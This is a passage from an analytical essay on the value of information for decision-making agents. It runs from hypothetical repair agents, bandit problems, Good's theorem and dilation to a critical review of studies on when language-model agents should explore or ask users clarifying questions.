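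With the Beta distributions used earlier, N's credence would rise to 2/3 after a success, and N would attempt the repair. After a failure it would fall to 1/3, and N would sell. N thinks the two results equally likely, so its expected payoff with the trial is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.583. The trial is worth 0.083 to N.

| Agent | Credence after a success | Credence after a failure | Value of one trial | Value of learning the exact success rate |
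|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| W | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.036 | 0.078 |
| S | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.002 | 0.020 |

Only N should watch if watching costs 0.05, but both N and W should if it costs 0.02. The last column shows the most that any number of further trials could be worth, so N should never spend more than 0.125 on testing, however little it knows.

An agent that stores 0.5 as a known chance would still have a credence of 0.5 after seeing a trial succeed, so it would value the trial at zero and never pay to watch it. N would make the same mistake if its designer kept only the number and discarded the distribution behind it. A Bayesian lost nothing by keeping only the number when the agents had to choose immediately, but here, with a trial costing 0.05, N would lose an expected 0.033 by doing so.

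The value of a trial depends on more than the weight of evidence. The agent with conflicting reports from two workshops doesn't know which of them its own machine resembles. One trial at the right workshop would move its credence to about 0.80 or 0.20, so the trial is worth 0.150, nearly twice what it is worth to N. Just learning which workshop is the right one would be worth 0.192.

### When ignorance is no reason to look

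According to EA Forum's *Value of information*, what information is worth depends on how likely it is to change the agent's decision and how much better the new decision would be. N has no evidence about whether its machine has an even number of screws, but it has no reason to count them.

Even a relevant observation can be worth nothing. If the buyer offers 0.45, as in the earlier example, one trial is worth 0.058 to N and 0.011 to W. It is worth nothing to S, which would still attempt the repair after a failure because its credence would be 0.495. S would prefer to sell only after twelve failures in a row. If the buyer offers only 0.3, one trial is worth nothing to N either, since a failure would leave its credence at 0.333. But two trials are worth 0.017, because two failures would lower its credence to 0.25. An agent that considers only one observation at a time would therefore stop looking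 too early.

The source must also be informative. Suppose the price is 0.5 again, but N cannot watch the trial and has to rely on a witness who reports the result correctly three times in four. The report is worth 0.042 to N, half as much as watching, so N should no longer pay 0.05 for it. If the witness were only guessing, the report would be worth nothing to N.

The value of an observation also depends on how directly it bears on the question. If an infallible expert could tell the agents whether their own repair would succeed, the answer would be worth 0.25 to each of them, because all three think a yes and a no equally likely and either would settle the matter. Weight of evidence affects the value of a trial because the agents learn about their own machine indirectly, through what the trial shows about the method's success rate.

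People do not always follow this reasoning. *Paying for confidence* (Eliaz and Schotter, 2010) reports experiments in which people about to make a risky decision were willing to pay for information that did not affect which option they should choose. They may simply have liked feeling sure. A designer could include that feeling in an agent's utility function, but most artificial agents do not need it.

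### Learning by trying

So far the agents have watched a trial and then made one decision. But often the only way to find out about an option is to choose it. In what statisticians call a *bandit problem*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and each time learns only about the option it tried.

Suppose each agent has several broken machines and, taking them in turn, can either sell each for a fixed price or attempt the repair. With one machine left, all three agents attempt the repair at any price below 0.5. With two left, N can attempt the first repair, then attempt the second only if the first succeeded. If the price *c* is above 0.5, N can expect 0.5 from the first machine and 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × *c* from the second. Selling both would bring 2*c*. The plans are equally good when *c* is 0.556, so N should attempt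 the first repair at any price below that.

| Machines left | Highest price at which N attempts the repair | W | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.524 | 0.502 |
| 3 | 0.591 | 0.540 | 0.503 |

N's limit keeps rising as the number of machines grows, because N could use what it learns in more later repairs, while S's limit hardly changes. At a price of 0.55 with three machines left, an agent that just picks the option with the higher expected payoff would sell every time, so even if the method worked nine times in ten, it would never find out.

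With many options and rounds, exact calculations take too long, so designers often use simpler rules. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws a success rate at random from its second-order distribution and acts as if that rate were the true one. At a price of 0.6, N would attempt the repair with probability 0.40, W with 0.32 and S with 0.02. Another family of rules values each option at an optimistic estimate. If the agents used the upper limits of their intervals in Walley's model (1, 0.667 and 0.510), N and W would attempt the repair and S would sell. This is the reverse of maximin, under which the lack of evidence made N and W more cautious. Optimism makes sense here because a failed attempt loses one machine but provides evidence that improves every later choice, though it would be a poor rule if one failure could destroy the workshop.

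### The tiger problem

In some problems the agent can collect observations separately from making its main decision, and it must decide when to stop. Researchers model these as *partially observable Markov decision processes*, in which the agent can't see the state of the world but receives signals about it. The standard small example is the tiger problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent has no reason to think either door more likely. Opening the safe door earns a reward of 10, and opening the other brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. The game usually restarts after the agent opens a door, but it is easier to analyze a version that the agent plays once and can leave at any time without further penalty.

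Opening a door immediately has an expected value of −45, so an agent that could not listen would leave. Opening is better than leaving only if the agent is more than 91% sure which door is safe. One sound makes it only 85% sure, which is not enough to change the decision, so an agent that could listen only once should leave without listening. Two sounds from the same side make it 97% sure, and opening is then worth 6.7. The best plan is to keep listening until one side is ahead by three sounds and then open the other door. This plan is worth about 5.2 after subtracting the penalty for listening an average of about 4.2 times.

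The agent needs only its credence that the tiger is on the left to carry out this plan. If it has heard three sounds from each side, it has more evidence than when it started, but its credence is back at 0.5 and it should continue as if it had heard nothing. The weight of its evidence makes no difference because the agent knows how reliable its hearing is. If it didn't know, the six conflicting sounds would be evidence that its hearing was poor, which would lower the value of listening again.

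Two agents with a credence of 0.5 can need different plans if their models of the world differ. If the tiger moved to a random door after each sound, listening would be worthless. An agent that mistakes a fixed but unknown state for a chance that resets each time will not listen, for the same reason that N would refuse to watch a trial if it stored its 0.5 as a known chance.

### Good's theorem

The value of information was never negative in these calculations, and it cannot be for a Bayesian agent. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that observing free evidence before a decision never lowers such an agent's expected utility, and raises it if some possible result would change the agent's choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies two forerunners of this result, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

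The proof compares an agent that chooses without looking with one that looks first. The first has to pick a single option for every possible result of the observation, so it gets the highest of the options' average values. The second can pick the best option for each result, so it gets the average of those best values. This is at least as high as what the first agent gets, because the second can always ignore what it saw and choose as the first would.

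The theorem is about expected value, so an agent can still be unlucky. N might see the trial succeed, attempt the repair and fail, when without the trial it would have sold for 0.5. The evidence must also be free, meaning that looking at it doesn't change the available options or their payoffs. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) describe someone deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* or go for a walk. An offer to reveal the murderer is not free, even if it costs no money, because it would spoil the book.

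Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good also assumed the agent is certain it will update by conditionalisation. Without that certainty, an agent may be rationally required to turn down free and relevant evidence. Suppose N can sell for 0.45 but fears it will misread its own log, attempting the repair after a failed trial and selling after a successful one. Reading the log correctly would gain it 0.058 and misreading it would lose it 0.108, so N should refuse the free trial if it thinks the chance of misreading is above 35%. This is a realistic worry for any agent whose later steps may handle evidence worse than its planner expects.

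### When learning widens an interval

For agents with credal sets, Good's theorem can fail because of *dilation*, in which learning something makes an interval wider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Roger White's puzzle about this, which we can adapt to the three agents. A mechanic has just tried the method on another machine and knows whether it worked. She writes the true statement, "it worked" or "it failed", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. She then paints over the heads and tails markings so that nobody else can tell which side is which, and tosses the coin.

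Before seeing how the coin landed, all three agents have a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads. If it lands with "it worked" facing up, it has landed heads if and only if the repair worked, so the agents' credence in heads must then equal their credence that the repair worked. With Walley's intervals, N's credence in heads goes from 0.5 to [0, 1], W's to [0.333, 0.667] and S's to [0.490, 0.510]. The same happens if "it failed" faces up.

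White thought this showed that something was wrong with credal sets. N knows in advance that it will end up with [0, 1] whatever it sees, so it seems it should already have that interval. One reply is that the interval leaves out part of N's belief. A probability function that gives the repair a 0.9 chance of having worked gives heads a probability of 0.9 after "it worked" and 0.1 after "it failed". These average to 0.5, its probability for heads before the toss, as they should. The same is true of every function in the set, and N's two possible sets are different even though their intervals match. Similarly, people with different precise credences about the repair would agree on heads before the toss and disagree afterwards, without any of them having made a mistake.

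These replies explain dilation but don't remove its effect on decisions. In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Whatever the division, the probability of black is 0.5, so the bet's expected value is 1. But if the agent learns which urn was selected, its credence in black becomes [0, 1] and the bet's expected value ranges from −1 to 3.

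An agent that uses maximin takes the bet if it has not learned the urn and declines it if it has. At the start, it can foresee that it expects to gain 1 if it stays ignorant and 0 if it learns, so it would give up anything up to 1 to avoid free evidence. More evidence partly protects an agent from this. If W saw White's coin and could make the same bet on heads, its expected gain would still be at least 0.33, so it would bet and have no reason to avoid looking.

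A credal set can have this problem even though Good's theorem applies to each function in it. Bradley and Steele explain why by treating the set as a committee. Mrs Black is sure that the first urn holds all the black marbles, and Mr White is sure that the second one does. Each would like to learn which urn the coin selected if they could then decide alone. But they must decide together, and each knows that the other's doubts will stop the committee from betting.

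Their solution is a more permissive rule, maximality. Once Mrs Black knows the urn, it permits her to bet or to decline, since neither is better under every function. At the start, learning could therefore be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5 to her, depending on the committee's later choices. Staying ignorant for a small fee is worth slightly less than 1, which falls inside that range, so maximality permits her either to learn or to pay to stay ignorant. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always permits learning free evidence, though it sometimes also permits paying to avoid it. They argue that no plausible rule for credal sets does better, and that it is enough that a rule never requires an agent to pay for ignorance.

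This doesn't help a designer much, because the agent might still pay. A better solution is to let the agent choose among complete plans, as W could when offered Elga's two bets. The plan "learn which urn it is, then bet anyway" is worth 1 under every function, and paying a fee to remain ignorant is always worth less. Both maximin and maximality then rule out the fee. Bradley and Steele reject this approach because they think an agent should treat its later choices as facts to predict. Odysseus did this when he had himself tied to the mast, knowing what he would do when he heard the sirens. But unlike Odysseus, who could not control his later self, an artificial agent can store a plan and follow it if its designer allows it to.

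Dilation needs an unusual arrangement of evidence, but maximin can also discourage ordinary searches. Suppose N can sell its machine for 0.5 or pay to watch trials first. Its credal set includes functions that make success almost impossible, and under those the trials will fail and N will have wasted its money. An N that uses maximin therefore pays nothing, however many trials are on offer, even though it has the most to learn in the Bayesian calculation. I think this is a stronger objection to maximin than the urn example.

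### Agents that minimise perplexity

An agent could keep looking until it feels ready to decide, instead of calculating the value of information. Pezzulo, Lorini and Calvi (2004), in *How do I Know how much I don't Know?*, tested this idea in a simulated card game. The player glimpses a card that is red or blue and can bid up to 10 credits on its colour. Before bidding, it can question as many witnesses as it likes. Each question takes one unit of time but costs no credits. A correct bid wins twice the stake, and a wrong one loses it.

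One type of agent measures its *perplexity*, which combines three quantities. *Uncertainty* is high when the agent's beliefs in red and in blue are about equally strong. *Contradiction* is high when both beliefs are strong. The agent has groups of sources that it considers sufficient, and its *ignorance* is the smallest share it has yet to consult in any one group. If someone considers the *New York Times* and CNN together sufficient for a weather forecast, reading only the newspaper leaves an ignorance of one half. The agent asks questions until its perplexity falls below a threshold and then bids.

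A second type maximises expected utility and keeps asking questions as long as it calculates a positive value of information. A third, the *satisficing* agent, takes the first bid or question it finds with a good enough expected utility. Pezzulo and colleagues ran 250 simulations of 100 bids each, and every player started with 1,000 credits.

| Scenario | Expected utility: credits (time) | Satisficing: credits (time) | Perplexity: credits (time) |
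|---|---|---|---|
| Player sees well | 1,641 (6,112) | 1,388 (987) | 1,622 (409) |
| Witnesses are reliable | 1,306 (9,207) | 1,102 (997) | 1,298 (603) |
| Witnesses often disagree | 1,803 (8,834) | 1,551 (1,156) | 1,563 (673) |

In the first two scenarios, the perplexity agent won almost as many credits as the expected-utility agent and asked about a fifteenth as many questions. When witnesses disagreed, it won 240 fewer credits. The expected-utility agent's extra questions earned only about 0.03 credits each, so the perplexity agent would have a higher net total if each question cost more than that.

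The comparison is unfair to expected utility, though, because Pezzulo and colleagues gave that agent a utility function that subtracts nothing for asking questions, so it will naturally ask too many. Its formula also gives a witness's two possible answers equal weight, even when one is much more likely, so it doesn't calculate the true value of information. The study shows that a record of which sources remain unasked can be a simple and effective guide to when to stop, but not that minimising perplexity is better than weighing a question's value against the drawback of asking it.

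Perplexity also does not depend on the stakes. An agent with a fixed perplexity threshold would question as many witnesses before bidding one credit as before bidding ten. A designer could make the threshold depend on the stakes, much as Hill's cautiousness coefficient does for credal sets, but this would approximate a calculation of the value of searching.

### Language models with stated odds

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, studied whether language-model agents can weigh the drawbacks of exploring against its benefits. Their method estimates how likely the relevant possibilities are and puts these probabilities in the agent's prompt. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers.

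The simplest task has three boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box or end the game by guessing. Each check multiplies the eventual prize by a discount γ, so a check removes little of the prize when γ is near 1 and most of it when γ is near 0. Ding and colleagues scored 100 games by comparing the model's moves with those of an optimal policy, whose average reward was 0.649.

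| Prompt | Moves match the optimal policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities, with reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |

The model needed both the probabilities and the chance to reason, but its reasoning may still have been sound when it did badly without the probabilities. In one game γ was 0.2 and the boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28. Without these numbers, the model treated the boxes as equally likely and decided to guess at once, since a guess was worth 1/3 and a check was worth at most 0.2. That was the right decision for an agent with no evidence, and the model did badly because it had no way of knowing which box to choose.

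The average reward is probably a better measure here than the match rate. Ding and colleagues describe the optimal policy as guessing when the most probable box has a probability above γ and checking that box otherwise. The first part is right, but checking is not always the best choice when the probability is lower. With three equally probable boxes and γ = 0.4, an immediate guess is worth 0.333, while checking first is worth 0.267.

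In a second task, the model answered 1,000 factual questions and could look up a document before each answer, but doing so discounted its reward. Looking up is worthwhile when the discounted chance of answering correctly with the document is at least as high as the chance of answering correctly without it. The model's stated confidence was a poor estimate of its chance without the document, with an average error of 0.618. Ding and colleagues reduced this error to 0.029 by adjusting the stated confidence to fit the model's record on other questions. With the adjusted estimates in its prompt, the model received an average reward of 0.293, compared with 0.283 without them. The gain was small, but the model became much more responsive to the size of the discount.

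The third task was to extract an answer from a data file of unknown format. The agent could test one feature of the format at a time, or guess the format and run code based on the guess. A small separate model turned hints in the file names into probabilities. Ding and colleagues also trained some agents by reinforcement learning. The trained agent that wasn't given these probabilities earned 0.259 and always ran at least one test before any code, even when the penalty for running code was small. The trained agent that was given them varied its approach with the penalties and earned 0.268. Its advantage was statistically significant when the penalty for running code was no larger than the penalty for a test, but not when it was larger.

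A further experiment compared different kinds of stated probability in this task. The trained agent earned a reward of 0.269 with the hints from file names and 0.251 with equal probabilities for every format. When the prompt gave a wrong format a probability of 95%, the reward fell to 0.203 and the agent ran code 2.26 times per task instead of 1.46. Confidence in a wrong format therefore did more harm than expressing ignorance through equal probabilities. But the trained agent that received no probabilities earned 0.259, slightly more than the agent with equal probabilities, so stating a default was no better than stating nothing.

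None of these prompts included how much evidence lay behind a probability. This didn't matter for the boxes and file formats, because one check removes all uncertainty about the thing checked, just as the infallible expert's answer does for the next repair. An experiment on whether language models search more when they have little evidence would need observations that leave some uncertainty, such as single trials of a method whose success rate is unknown.

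## When a language-model agent should ask the user

An agent working for a user can run trials, look things up, or ask the user a question, and sometimes only the user knows the answer. Users often give language-model agents *underspecified requests*, which leave open something the user cares about and the agent needs to know.

Suppose an owner tells S to try the repair method on a machine. The request is complete, and S is 0.5 confident that the repair will work. Another agent receives the request "get this machine running again". It knows two methods that always work: a patch that takes an hour and lasts a month, and an overhaul that takes a week and lasts for years. The owner wants one and has no use for the other, and the agent thinks the owner is equally likely to want either, so it is also 0.5 confident that it will do what the owner wants.

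If success is worth 1, asking the owner is worth 0.5 to the second agent, because the answer would make it certain which method to use. Asking is worth nothing to S, because the owner knows nothing about the method's success rate. N would also report 0.5 if the owner told it to try the method, but it should run a trial instead of asking. An agent that asks the user whenever its confidence is below 0.6 would ask pointlessly in two of these three cases. Changing the threshold would not help, because the confidence is the same in all three.

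A low score can also have both causes. If the patch and the overhaul each worked only 80% of the time, the second agent's confidence would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Asking the owner would raise it to 0.8, but the owner's answer could not raise it further.

### Uncertainty in a conversation

Machine-learning researchers usually call uncertainty epistemic if more data can reduce it and aleatoric if it is irreducible. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that this division does not hold when an agent can talk to its user.

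The uncertainty left by a user's words can be called reducible, or epistemic, because the agent can still ask a follow-up question. It can also be called irreducible, or aleatoric, if the agent's input is defined as exactly what the user has written so far, because a follow-up question produces a longer conversation, which is a different input with its own uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues, adapting a suggestion that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen made about engineering models in 2009, treat the uncertainty as epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking, then as aleatoric, and as epistemic again if the agent thinks of another question. The label therefore depends on what someone intends to do about the uncertainty.

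Researchers disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty even when no conversation is involved. Suppose an agent has concluded that a method either always works on a certain model of machine or never does. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if the term means how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to zero if it means how many hypotheses remain. Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can also be nearly interchangeable in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a comparison of many methods in which the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

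They accept that the terms are still useful during training, such as when engineers choose which examples to collect. Their argument about dialogue shows that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what the agent can observe, much as resilience depends on what it might learn. An agent can calculate the value of information without labelling uncertainty as reducible or irreducible, but it does need to distinguish what the user could tell it from what it could learn only from a trial.

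Kirchhof and colleagues propose *underspecification uncertainty* as a category of its own. Let *x* be the conversation so far, *t* a task the user may have in mind, and *y* a possible response. Then, writing their integral as a sum:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *t*) P(*t* | *x*)

An agent can be unsure how to respond because it does not know the task, or because it knows the task but not the right response. The user can usually help with the first problem by explaining what they want. A user may also leave out a detail of the task, such as which country they mean when they ask when the first Harry Potter film came out. Min and colleagues (2020) found ambiguities like this in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries.

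More training cannot supply details the user has not given. But users may not know a missing detail either, and they lose interest if an agent asks too many questions. If the agent instead fills in the details itself, its answer may depend on assumptions the user never sees.

### Separate scores for the action and the request

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested a simple way to separate the two causes of low confidence. Before each action, the prompt tells the agent to rate its *request uncertainty* from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that the goal has one correct interpretation, 0.5 means that it leaves open a choice about which the user probably has a preference, and 1 means that critical details are missing. If the score is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification. The agent also reports its *action confidence*, how likely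 its chosen action is to make progress given its current understanding of the goal. An agent in S's position should report low action confidence and low request uncertainty. The agent choosing between the patch and the overhaul should report high request uncertainty.

Matsnev compared this method with two others that use only a confidence score. In one, the agent forgets its earlier scores. In the other, called Uncertainty-Aware Memory, it keeps them in its history along with its explanations. The prompts for both told the agent to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous.

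Matsnev made half of the tasks in two existing benchmarks underspecified. In the shopping tasks, he removed attributes such as colour and material but kept the product type and price limit. In the household tasks, which take place in a text simulation, he removed either the object or its destination, leaving requests like "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an underspecified task, it received the original instruction and could continue. Each method attempted 100 tasks per benchmark with each of five models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B.

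The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's requests for clarification that concerned underspecified tasks, and recall is the share of underspecified tasks on which it asked for clarification. The table shows results averaged over the five models.

| Tasks | Method | F1 | Correct decisions to ask or not | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
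| Shopping | One score | 0.18 | 32% | 10.0% |
| Shopping | One score, kept in memory | 0.21 | 29% | 7.9% |
| Shopping | Two scores | 0.46 | 49% | 10.3% |
| Household | One score | 0.39 | 58% | 41.2% |
| Household | One score, kept in memory | 0.50 | 63% | 41.1% |
| Household | Two scores | 0.68 | 68% | 37.3% |

On the household tasks, the second score raised F1 by 73% over the forgetful agent and by 36% over the agent that remembered its scores. It gave the highest F1 for every model on the shopping tasks and for four of the five models on the household tasks.

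These gains are less impressive when compared with an agent that always asks. Because half the tasks were underspecified, such an agent would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. The two-score agents barely exceeded this on the household tasks and fell well short of it on the shopping tasks. Accuracy is a fairer measure, because always asking would be correct only 50% of the time. Measured this way, the agents recognised incomplete household requests to some extent but did no better than chance on the shopping tasks.

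GPT-5.1 did especially badly on the shopping tasks, where it asked about only 10.5% of the underspecified requests even with two scores. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 raised this to 12.5%, so the model was failing to treat the requests as incomplete rather than narrowly missing the threshold. On the household tasks, where a missing object or destination is more obvious, it asked about 48% of the underspecified requests, and 94% of its clarifying questions were justified.

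The same score also meant different things from different models. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp had its highest F1 at a threshold of 0.75, but at that threshold GPT-5.1 asked about fewer than 4% of the underspecified requests. A designer would therefore have to choose a threshold for each model and task.

The experiment does not show that separating the scores caused the improvement. The two-score prompt also told the agent to "be meticulous" and to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option, while the other prompts contained only the general instruction to seek clarification. A fairer comparison would give the same instructions to an agent with one score.

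Agents that made better decisions about when to ask did not reliably complete more tasks. Across all five models and five benchmarks (the two modified ones and three standard ones), average task success was 28.6% with one score, 27.8% when agents remembered their scores, and 27.0% with two scores. Matsnev calls this decline *capability dilution*. He found runs in which the two-score agent reasoned at length about whether the request was complete, then gave only a perfunctory reason for its action. GPT-5.1's success on simulated websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%, though it rose slightly on the standard household tasks.

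Diluted reasoning is a plausible explanation, but the averages are weak evidence for it. Each average covers about 2,500 runs, so a fall of 1.6 percentage points is about 1.3 standard errors if the runs are independent. The fall on the modified household tasks comes from one model, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, whose success rate dropped from 54.0% to 22.9%. The average for the other four models rose from 38.0% to 40.9%.

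The agents also remained overconfident about their actions. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate with every method on every benchmark, by an average of 0.24 to 0.66. Combining the confidence scores from a whole run could make them look better than they were. On the standard household tasks, the geometric mean of an agent's scores predicted failure well, but replacing the scores with random numbers worked about as well, because failed runs had more steps and this mean tends to fall as steps are added.

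Request uncertainty also does not measure how much the agent knows about the user. A request for "a shirt" leaves the colour open whether the agent has never met the user or has seen them buy forty black shirts. The scale measures how much the request omits, so an agent that follows it literally would ask about colour in both cases. It would need some record of its evidence about the user to know that the question is probably unnecessary in the second case.

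### Questions chosen by ignorance mass

*INFOGATHERER* (2026) describes a system that keeps such a record using Dempster-Shafer theory. The system is designed for cases where a client gives an incomplete account of a medical or legal problem and the agent must choose the correct answer from several.

The agent first retrieves passages from textbooks or legal sources. A language model uses them to build a network linking the possible answers to facts the client could supply, such as symptoms. For each link, the model reads the relevant passages and divides a unit of belief among single answers, pairs of answers and the full set. If a passage is vague or contradicts itself, the model assigns some belief to the full set as ignorance mass. When passages disagree, the system applies Yager's rule once, after combining them all.

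To choose a question, the agent considers each fact it has not yet asked about. It works out how every possible answer would change its beliefs and weights the results by its current pignistic probabilities. It then compares the expected reduction in two quantities:

nonspecificity = Σ m(A) log(2^|A| − 1)

discord = −Σ m(A) log m(A)

Here m(A) is the mass on a set A, and |A| is the number of answers in it. Nonspecificity is high when much of the mass is on large sets, and discord is high when the mass is spread over competing sets. We can calculate both for the three repair agents from their subjective-logic masses, using base-2 logarithms.

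| Agent | Mass on success, on failure, on both together | Nonspecificity | Discord |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0, 0, 1 | 1.58 | 0 |
| W | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| S | 0.490, 0.490, 0.020 | 0.03 | 1.12 |

Adding nonspecificity and discord would make W look more uncertain than N. To avoid this, the system chooses questions that reduce nonspecificity until it falls below a set level, and only then chooses questions that reduce discord. An agent like N would therefore look for any evidence that favours some answers over others, while an agent like S would look for evidence to decide between them.

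The agent stops when one answer has a pignistic probability of at least 0.85. If it has not reached this threshold after 15 turns, it declines to answer. With four possible answers, the ignorance mass can be at most 0.2 when the agent reaches the threshold. The rule doesn't account for the stakes or how much trouble each question causes the client. It would also work badly for S, which could never become 85% sure by asking an owner about a repair with an even chance of success.

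The most relevant test in *INFOGATHERER* compares the system with a variant that extracts a single probability from the documents wherever the original uses masses. When the documents do not support a probability, the variant treats all possibilities as equally likely. Both versions use the same documents and choose questions by their expected information. The researchers removed facts from each of 211 questions from a bar exam and 1,273 from medical exams, gave those facts to a simulated client, and had both versions answer the questions.

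| Exam and model | With belief masses: success (turns) | With point probabilities: success (turns) | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, gpt-5-nano | 66.5% (5.9) | 61.3% (6.2) | 1.1 |
| Legal, Qwen3 32B | 64.3% (5.4) | 57.9% (5.7) | 1.4 |
| Medical, gpt-5-nano | 69.3% (7.4) | 67.5% (8.3) | 1.0 |
| Medical, Qwen3 32B | 68.1% (7.1) | 64.2% (8.0) | 2.1 |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats the two versions' results as independent. With gpt-5-nano, the masses led to about 11 more correct answers on the legal exam and 23 more on the medical one. Either difference could easily be due to chance. A question-by-question comparison might be more conclusive, since both versions answered the same questions. The version with masses did better in all four comparisons and needed fewer turns each time, so the masses probably helped a little.

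The comparison also does not show why the belief masses helped. The variant has no ignorance mass, but it also has to use a uniform default wherever the documents give no information. A Bayesian agent with second-order distributions would also have a default, but it could record how little evidence supported it. The experiment did not include such an agent, so it is better evidence against treating a default as an ordinary probability than for preferring belief masses to every Bayesian alternative.

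Other choices made a larger difference than using masses. With gpt-5-nano on the legal exam, the point-probability variant scored 61.3%, while Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier method that plans questions without the network, scored 32.8%, so most of the system's advantage there did not depend on the masses. With Qwen3 32B, however, the earlier method scored 60.8% and beat the variant. On the medical exam, success rose from 69.3% to 74.6% when the model wrote its own reference document instead of using the textbook passages, a gain almost three times as large as the one from masses.

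The simplest baseline, which has the model choose at each turn whether to answer or ask a question, scored 17.1% on the legal exam with gpt-5-nano. Guessing at random among the four options would score about 25%, so missing information cannot be the only reason for its low score.

These results are limited evidence about real conversations because the clients were simulated. Each client was a language model with a list of the missing facts and instructions to answer from it. Real patients and legal clients forget things, misunderstand questions and sometimes have reasons not to answer. Also, not every exam question required the agent to ask. In one medical example, the agent must give the normal pressures in the right ventricle of a patient's heart, and the missing facts include that the patient's pressures are all normal. A model could answer from general medical knowledge without learning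 anything about the patient. The results therefore show that the system works with cooperative, well-informed clients, and belief masses may give it a small advantage.

### Weighing a question against the interruption

Neither Matsnev's threshold nor the 0.85 stopping rule accounts for the stakes. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the owner wants the overhaul. Asking would raise its chance of choosing correctly from 0.9 to 1, so asking is worth a tenth of what the right choice is worth. If interrupting the owner has a disutility of 0.05, the agent should ask only if the right choice is worth more than 0.5. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below 0.85 would never ask here, and one with a threshold of 0.95 would always ask, whatever the right choice is worth.

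*Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models. At each turn, the agent estimates the value of information for several possible questions and subtracts a fixed amount for the user's time and effort. It asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts.

Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping with incomplete requests. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model judge when it was ready, and asking until its stated confidence reached a threshold. They tried several thresholds and numbers of questions for each setting and compared their method with the best of these. Without such tuning, their method did at least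 as well in 18 of 20 conditions.

One test combined guessing an animal, worth 1, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. Each question carried the same deduction in both tasks. The value-of-information agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after the confidence-threshold agent had stopped. The table gives Gemini's scores on this test as the deduction per question rises.

| Deduction per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
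|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

At the highest deduction, the agent would have done better by asking no questions. It probably overestimated the value of its questions, because an agent that estimated their value correctly would not expect to do worse by asking.

The method requires the language model to supply a full probability distribution over everything the user might want, even if it has no information about this user. A distribution based on what most people want looks the same as one based on long experience with the user. If the model assigns 97% probability to a preference it has only assumed, it will assign almost no value to asking about it.

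The model also does not update its distribution by conditionalisation. For each possible answer, the program adds the question and answer to the conversation and prompts the model for a new distribution. Nothing guarantees that the new distributions are consistent with the old one. Suppose the model now assigns the overhaul a probability of 0.5, but would assign it 0.7 whether the owner answered yes or no. The program would assign the question a value of 0.2, although the answer makes no difference. Good's theorem does not rule out this result, because it assumes that the agent conditionalises.

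Dong and colleagues checked whether the models' top-ranked possibility was correct as often as its stated probability implied. The models were reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases. This check does not cover the probabilities of the other possibilities, which also affect how useful a question is.

How much the missing record of evidence matters depends on the question. If the owner can say "overhaul", that answer settles the decision, as the infallible expert's did, and its value depends only on the agent's current probabilities. The weight of evidence matters more in the flight task, where the agent sees a user's earlier choices and can ask about their preferences before predicting their next choice. One answer should change the agent's predictions a lot if it has seen few of the user's choices, but only slightly if it has seen many consistent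 ones.

### Training agents to ask

Researchers have also tried to train models to ask better questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked for clarification every time or asked vague questions that did not recover the missing information. They propose a training method with separate rewards for asking useful questions and for knowing when to ask. The first reward depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a second model, which does not change during training, assigns to the correct answer. The second depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so the agent cannot do well by asking every time.

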